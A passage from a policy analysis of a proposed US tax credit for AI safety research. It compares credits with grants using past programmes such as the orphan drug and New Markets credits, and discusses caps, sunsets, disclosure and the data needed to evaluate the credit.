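Rapid growth can make a credit a target for cuts. The orphan drug credit cost $0.1 billion in fiscal 2000, according to OMB, and about $2.3 billion in 2017, an average increase of 20% a year. Treasury expected it to reach $15.3 billion in 2027 and to cost $75 billion over the ten years from 2018. Congress then cut the rate from 50% to 25% in the 2017 tax law, when it needed revenue to pay for other tax cuts.

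The forecast raised the estimated savings from cutting the credit. If the credit had been expected to stay at $2.3 billion a year, halving it would have saved about $11 billion over ten years. On Treasury's forecast, the same change could save up to $37.5 billion. Congress relied on JCT's estimates rather than Treasury's, but a higher forecast raises the estimated savings in either case.

The credit has kept growing from its lower level. The U.S. Treasury puts it at $1.96 billion in 2025 and $4.83 billion in 2035, an increase of more than 9% a year. That is almost twice the growth rate the Treasury forecasts for the research credit.

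Treasury's old forecast, which put the orphan drug credit at $10.5 billion in 2025, also turned out to be much too high. Halving the credit's rate should have reduced that to about $5.2 billion, but the current estimate is less than $2 billion. Some companies may have claimed the research credit instead once the orphan drug credit became less generous. The forecast also assumed that costs would keep rising by about 21% a year, which is a reason to treat the example of 40% growth in safety research with caution.

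### The clean energy credits

The clean energy credits grew faster and were cut more deeply. When Congress created or expanded them in 2022, the official estimate of their cost was about $270 billion over ten years. Most had no overall cap, so the cost depended on how many companies built wind farms or batteries and how many people bought electric cars. In February 2024, CBO raised its cost projections by more than $400 billion, partly because new federal emissions standards would encourage people to buy electric cars.

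In 2025 Congress cut many of these credits, partly to offset the cost of the rest of that year's tax law, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. The table compares Treasury's estimates for fiscal 2026 to 2034 from before and after the law. It leaves out credits paid in cash.

| $ billion | Estimate in 2024 | Estimate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy production credit | 280.4 | 110.9 |
| Energy investment credit | 115.3 | 37.4 |
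| Clean vehicle credits | 91.0 | 0.5 |
| Clean fuel production credit | 13.0 | 53.1 |

The last row shows that Congress extended the credit for clean fuels, which benefits farmers who grow crops for biofuel, and that the credit's expected cost quadrupled. Congress therefore did not cut every credit that was expensive or labeled clean.

The research credit is an even clearer exception. Its cost tripled between 2017 and 2025, yet the 2025 law left its rates unchanged and made research deductions more generous. As a credit grows, Congress can raise more money by cutting it, but a majority must also be willing to do so. The research credit had supporters in both parties, while only one party had voted for the clean energy credits.

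In the ten-year example, halving the safety credit's rate in Year 10 would save about $5.2 billion a year, while halving the grant programme would save about $0.3 billion. A Congress looking for revenue would have far more reason to cut the credit, and developers would then lose the most support when they were doing the most safety research.

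## Can a subsidy be both stable and open to review?

By default, a tax credit is more stable than a grant, while a grant's cost is easier to control and its recipients are public. But Congress can change each of these features separately. It can cap a credit, publish who claims it, or fund grants for several years at a time.

### A sunset with an evaluation attached

An expiry date alone did not make Congress study the research credit before renewing it. A stronger law would also set a date for an evaluation, name an agency to carry it out, and give that agency money and access to tax returns. If a safety credit ended after ten years, the law could require the agency to publish its findings after nine, leaving Congress a year to decide whether to renew it.

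Washington State adopted a similar approach in 2013. A new tax break there ends after ten years unless legislators choose another date, and the bill that creates it must state the tax break's purpose and the data needed to judge it. But legislators can make exceptions. In November 2013 they extended existing tax breaks for aircraft makers from 2024 to 2040, hoping to persuade Boeing to build its 777X airliner in the state.

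Congress would find it just as hard to bind itself. It could adopt a rule against renewing the credit without a published evaluation, but Kleinbard (2010) points out in *Tax Expenditure Framework Legislation* that either chamber can waive a procedural rule like this, even one written into a statute. Congress could instead write the credit so that its rate fell from 25% to 10% if no evaluation appeared on time. But developers would then lose money because an agency had missed a deadline, and an administration that disliked the credit could cut it by delaying the evaluation.

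How long a subsidy runs before it expires also matters. Perkins argues in *Breaking the Spell of Tax Budget Magic* that scholars who debate whether tax breaks should be temporary or permanent overlook the flawed budget rules that make temporary ones attractive. If Congress picks an expiry date to reduce the official cost estimate, the subsidy may well expire too early for a useful evaluation.

### A cap on the total

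The New Markets Tax Credit, which encourages investment in low-income areas, has a fixed annual limit. Investors get a credit worth 39% of their investment, spread over seven years, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). They must invest through organisations that have won a share of the limit, which is $5 billion of investment a year, so one year's allocation can produce at most $1.95 billion of credits.

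The table shows what the U.S. Treasury expects three credits to cost.

| $ billion | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2035 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Markets credit | 1.31 | 1.45 | 11% |
| Low-income housing credit | 14.45 | 24.45 | 69% |
| Research credit | 36.06 | 60.04 | 67% |

The housing credit also has limits, but the main one rises with population and prices, and Congress raised it again in 2025. A cap therefore controls costs only as tightly as Congress sets it. The New Markets cap does not rise with inflation, although the Biden administration proposed that it should, according to the NMTC Coalition (2024), which campaigns for the credit. At 2% inflation, $5 billion in ten years will buy only what $4.1 billion buys now.

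Because the credit is capped, officials have to choose among applicants. The Community Development Financial Institutions (CDFI) Fund, a Treasury office, allocates the credit through a competitive application process, according to Thomson Reuters' *10B in New Markets Tax Credit Allocations Announced*. Greenberg Traurig's *US Treasury Announces $10 Billion Allocation of New Markets Tax Credit Awards* (2025) reports that the office awarded $10 billion to 142 organisations in December 2025, in amounts from $20 million to $95 million. The round covered both 2024 and 2025, so applicants for the 2024 allocations waited until the end of 2025.

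A safety credit with the same design would need officials to compare proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller developers and decide which research deserved support, as NSF does when it awards grants. In a similar arrangement for coal, two agencies awarded tax credits to selected energy companies. A Cato Institute article describes those awards as in effect a transfer of hundreds of millions of dollars from the government to the companies.

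Choosing winners also brings back some of the political risk that an ordinary credit avoids. Congress made the New Markets credit permanent in July 2025, after years of temporary extensions that had made long-term planning difficult. But *Treasury Pairs New Markets Tax Credit Awards with Program Reforms*, the CDFI Fund's announcement of the December awards, said the Treasury would change the terms of its agreements with the winners and monitor whether they complied with the President's executive orders. The Treasury also threatened to cancel unused credits and take back past awards from organisations that broke the rules. An individual organisation's award may therefore be no more secure than most grants, even though the programme now is.

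Competition would let reviewers compare companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly missed one, as they can for grants. With only a handful of developers, though, the sample would be small.

### A cap without a competition

Congress could avoid the competition by dividing a fixed sum among everyone who qualifies, as some states do with their research credits. Kleinbard explains that paying the first claimants in full and the rest nothing would not work well, because companies file tax returns after the year has ended.

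Under a shared cap, developers wouldn't know the credit rate when they planned their research. With a cap of $500 million, a 25% credit could be paid in full on up to $2 billion of qualifying research. If companies claimed for $4 billion, each would get only 12.5%. In the earlier example, where safety research grows by 40% a year, spending reaches $41.3 billion in the tenth year, and the rate would fall to 1.2%. The treasury's cost would stay at $500 million, but the incentive would almost disappear. Any developer that exaggerated its claim by relabelling other work as safety research would also take money from its competitors.

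Kleinbard suggests another form of cost control, an automatic tax increase. Congress would set a ceiling, as a percentage of GDP, on the cost of a group of business tax breaks or of a single new one. If the projected five-year cost exceeded the ceiling, businesses would pay a surcharge to cover the excess. A safety developer could then rely on its 25% rate, but a restaurant chain that had never claimed the credit might have to pay for the credit's growth. Kleinbard expects the threat of the surcharge to make Congress act before it is imposed. Congress could also repeal the surcharge before it took effect, as it has repeatedly cancelled the automatic cuts under the 2010 pay-as-you-go law.

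### Publishing the claims

Disclosure doesn't require a cap. Congress could make publication a condition of the credit and create an exception to the law that keeps tax returns confidential. The CDFI Fund publishes a list of New Markets awards. Disclosure can also apply to tax breaks that companies claim without a competition. Washington State's 2013 law makes public how much each company saved from a new tax break after two years, with some exceptions.

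ARI's proposal would require developers to publish their research findings and their policies for managing risk, but not how much credit they received. Publishing the amounts would be more revealing for safety research than for research in general. If a company received $10 million from a 25% credit, anyone could work out that it had claimed $40 million in safety research spending. Investors, journalists and Congress could compare that figure with the company's promises and its other spending.

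Competitors could use the figures too, and a sudden increase might reveal a large new project. Delaying publication by two years would reduce that risk but make the figures less useful in a fast-moving field. Readers could not tell from the amounts alone whether the research was good or whether the company would have done it anyway. A developer could also cite a large credit as evidence of its commitment to safety, which would give it another reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research.

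### Paying part of the credit in cash

When a credit is refundable, some of its cost appears in the ordinary spending accounts, because the cash payments count as outlays. The semiconductor factory credit already works this way. The U.S. Treasury expects it to reduce revenue by $23.1 billion and add $17.7 billion of outlays over fiscal 2026 to 2035, so about 43% of its cost will appear as spending.

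How much of the credit appears as spending depends on the claimants' profits. If a developer earns a $100 million safety credit in a year when it owes no tax, the whole amount is an outlay. If it earns the same amount in a later year when it makes a large profit, the credit only reduces revenue. The credit would therefore become less visible as AI companies became more profitable and needed it less.

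Recording the outlay would not give Congress a yearly vote either, because the payments would be mandatory spending, and it would not identify the companies that receive them. Refundability mainly helps developers with losses, though it also improves the record of the cost.

### Longer funding for grants

Stability is the main thing grants lack. Congress can provide it by appropriating money for several years at once, appropriating it in advance, or writing the funding into standing law. None of these stops a later Congress from taking the money back.

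In 2003 Congress gave Project BioShield $5.6 billion to spend over ten years on drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks. The long-term fund was meant to convince drug companies that the government would still buy their products once they were ready. Later Congresses moved or cancelled more than $2 billion of this money. Much of that went to related work, such as developing new treatments and preparing for pandemic flu, so the wider field kept its funding better than BioShield did. When the ten years ended, BioShield went back to yearly appropriations.

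An advance appropriation is money that Congress votes one or more years before an agency can use it. Congress funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead for decades, partly to protect it from political pressure. In July 2025 Congress passed the Rescissions Act, which cancelled about $1.1 billion already voted for the corporation for fiscal 2026 and 2027. Because the money had been voted early, opponents could cancel two years of funding in a single vote, and the corporation began to close within weeks. By contrast, Congress has funded veterans' medical care a year ahead since fiscal 2011, and has kept that arrangement and extended it to other veterans' benefits. Political support seems to explain the difference, rather than the way Congress voted the money.

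Mandatory funding can still be cut or used to replace other spending, as happened with the Prevention and Public Health Fund. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave the fund $15 billion over ten years and $2 billion a year after that, without yearly votes. In 2012 Congress cut it by $6.25 billion over nine years to help pay for other health spending. Appropriators also used some of what remained to replace money they would otherwise have voted for public health, so the fund increased public health spending by less than its budget. Appropriators could similarly respond to a mandatory fund for AI safety grants by reducing NSF's existing safety research.

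*Tax Expenditures the Size and Efficiency of Government*, a Tax Policy Center paper, describes open-ended growth as common to tax expenditures and large benefit programmes. Mandatory funding with a fixed total would at least avoid that growth.

### Which agency should run the subsidy?

If either instrument can have almost any of these features, the choice between them might seem mainly administrative. Weisbach and Nussim (2004) argue in *The Integration of Tax and Spending Programs* that putting a subsidy in the tax code has little or nothing to do with tax policy, and that Congress should ask which agency can run it best, much as a company decides how to divide itself into departments. If the payments and conditions stay the same, moving the subsidy out of the tax code shortens the code but gives the same work to another agency, so government policy as a whole becomes no simpler or fairer.

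One agency can coordinate related tasks easily, while separate agencies let their staff specialise. Weisbach and Nussim give the extreme example of the IRS running national defence. Tax examiners and soldiers could keep doing their own jobs but would have nothing useful to coordinate. The earned income tax credit fits the IRS better, because the agency already measures workers' incomes. Food stamps don't suit the IRS, because a family may need help this month and the tax system uses yearly income.

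This test gives a mixed result for AI safety research. The IRS already checks companies' wages and research costs, and it can reach every developer without asking for applications. But it has little expertise in judging whether an experiment makes AI safer, which is closer to the work of NIST and NSF. *Tax Coordination*, a law journal article, describes the same problem in social policy. The IRS's budget is declining, so it has to choose between hiring more examiners and training them to run programmes outside its field. Commentators have suggested turning such tax breaks into spending, or leaving them in the tax code and letting expert agencies run them.

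Agencies can also share the work of administering a tax credit. Weisbach and Nussim mention a tax credit for college tuition that applied only to students at institutions that met the Education Department's rules. NIST could similarly decide which safety research qualified while the IRS checked the costs. NIST would need much the same staff as a grant programme if it approved every project, but if it only defined broad categories, developers would still classify their own work.

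Weisbach and Nussim also explain why Congress might not want to make a credit too much like a grant. Stanley Surrey criticised tax breaks for having no limit and letting people declare themselves eligible. The two reply that these features also make tax breaks cheap and simple to run. A safety credit with a cap, a competition and detailed reports would lose most of that simplicity. Congress might then do better to fund grants, which universities and charities could also receive.

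### Why the form still matters

Weisbach and Nussim deliberately leave out lobbying, industries' influence over the agencies that deal with them, and most of the politics of Congress. They accept Surrey's point that unequal budget rules can distort the choice between taxes and spending, but they doubt that tax breaks are harder to see. In their view, the mortgage interest deduction is no less visible than the government's implicit guarantee of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and lobbyists fully understand both.

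Kleinbard replies that the rules favour tax subsidies so strongly that Congress uses them even where the tax system has no advantage in delivering the money. The tax committees can close a loophole and spend the revenue on a new credit, which doesn't have to compete with other committees' programmes. Kleinbard's example is "Cash for Clunkers", which paid people to replace old cars with more efficient ones. A tax credit could have achieved almost the same result, but it might not have had to compete on equal terms with other stimulus proposals.

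Kleinbard would therefore treat capped credits as appropriations. The committee that knows the subject would design the credit, and the Appropriations Committees would fund it within their yearly limit. The budget would also count a tax-free credit at the value of an equivalent taxable grant, so at the 21% corporate rate, a $100 million credit would count as about $127 million. These rules would remove the bias, but the credit would then need a yearly vote, and recipients would lose the main advantage of a permanent credit.

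Kysar argues in *Tax Law and the Eroding Budget Process* that budget rules distort tax laws, as the many expiry dates in the 2017 act show, and that pressure to pass tax laws increasingly changes the budget rules. The Senate's use of a current policy baseline in 2025 fits the second claim. A safety credit designed around today's rules might therefore face different ones when it comes up for renewal.

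Public support also differs by form. Clarke and Fox found that some benefits were about ten points more popular as tax breaks than as cash. They thought it very unlikely that people preferred tax breaks because the IRS can run them more efficiently. Help for poor households has also shifted towards the tax system. The tax scholar Shaviro (2014), discussing work by Susannah Tahk, notes that the earned income tax credit grew over two decades while direct cash grants declined.

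Weisbach and Nussim argue most convincingly that Congress should compare the programmes that different institutions would actually produce. But Congress is one of those institutions, and its tax committees and appropriators treat similar programmes differently. Administrative skill is a good basis for deciding who should judge safety research, but not for predicting which form of funding would last.

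### Is ten years the right length?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants its ten-year sunset to prompt a review of the credit, but does not say who would carry out the review, when it would start or what data it would use.

Ten years is much longer than any of the research credit's temporary extensions, which lasted between six months and five years. The extra time would help evaluators as well as companies. A company whose tax year is the calendar year can file its return as late as October of the following year. The table assumes evaluators need a year to do their study and Congress needs another year to act on it.

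| Length of a new credit | Years of tax returns available when the study begins |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 |
| 2 years | 0 |
| 5 years | 2 |
| 10 years | 7 |

A new two-year credit would expire before anyone could properly evaluate it. By the 1990s, however, Congress could have evaluated the research credit using tax returns from many earlier years, so the short term does not excuse the lack of systematic review.

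Ten years is a long time in AI. If Congress had enacted a credit for 2017 to 2026, it would have begun before researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and almost six years before ChatGPT. Lawmakers could not have listed tests for whether a chatbot helps people make weapons, or methods for monitoring AI agents that write and run software. If the list of qualifying research had stayed the same, companies might have kept earning credits for work that had become routine, while newer safety work did not qualify.

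Congress could set different schedules for the rate and the definition. It might fix the rate at 25% for ten years but require the Treasury and NIST to revise the list of qualifying research every year or two. A project that qualified when it began could keep qualifying for three years, so a revision would not cut off research halfway through. The government would pay for some outdated work, but no project could rely on an old definition for the whole decade.

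An interim evaluation at the end of the fifth year could use tax returns from the first three. If it found that companies were mostly relabelling existing research, Congress could act without waiting another five years. Developers would have to accept that the credit, like any tax provision, might change before its expiry date.

### What to measure from the first year

ARI expects the published risk policies to give researchers concrete measures of each developer's commitment. A policy can show what a company has promised, but evaluators would need other information to judge whether the credit caused it to do more research. Much of that information would be difficult to reconstruct later.

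| Data to collect | What they would help to show |
|---|---|
| Safety spending for three years before the credit, using the same definition | Whether spending grew faster after the credit began |
| Number of safety researchers, their hours and their pay | Whether the money bought more work or higher salaries |
| Total research spending and computing power, with the safety share | Whether safety grew relative to capabilities |
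| A short description of each project, and how the company classified it before | Whether companies relabelled existing work |
| Safety and research credits earned, used and saved | The full cost, including future claims |
| When each finding was published, and what the company left out | Whether other developers could use the results |
| Safety spending by developers that do not claim | What might have happened without the credit |

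The spending figures from before the credit are the most urgent to collect. ARI's requirement that spending exceed the previous year's would already produce one year of these figures, but a company would have a reason to understate its spending for that year to make its increase look larger. Three years of figures, which the IRS could check against payroll and computing bills, would be harder to manipulate.

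Tax returns can't supply the data for the last row, because a company that doesn't claim the credit has no reason to report its safety spending to the IRS. NSF's statistics centre already surveys companies about their research every year and could add a question about AI safety. Adding it before Congress passed a credit would make the answers less likely to reflect what companies hoped to claim.

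Evaluators with legal access to the individual records could match a company's claims to its projects and ask independent researchers whether the results were useful. If there are only a few large claimants, a detailed study of each might reveal more than a statistical average.
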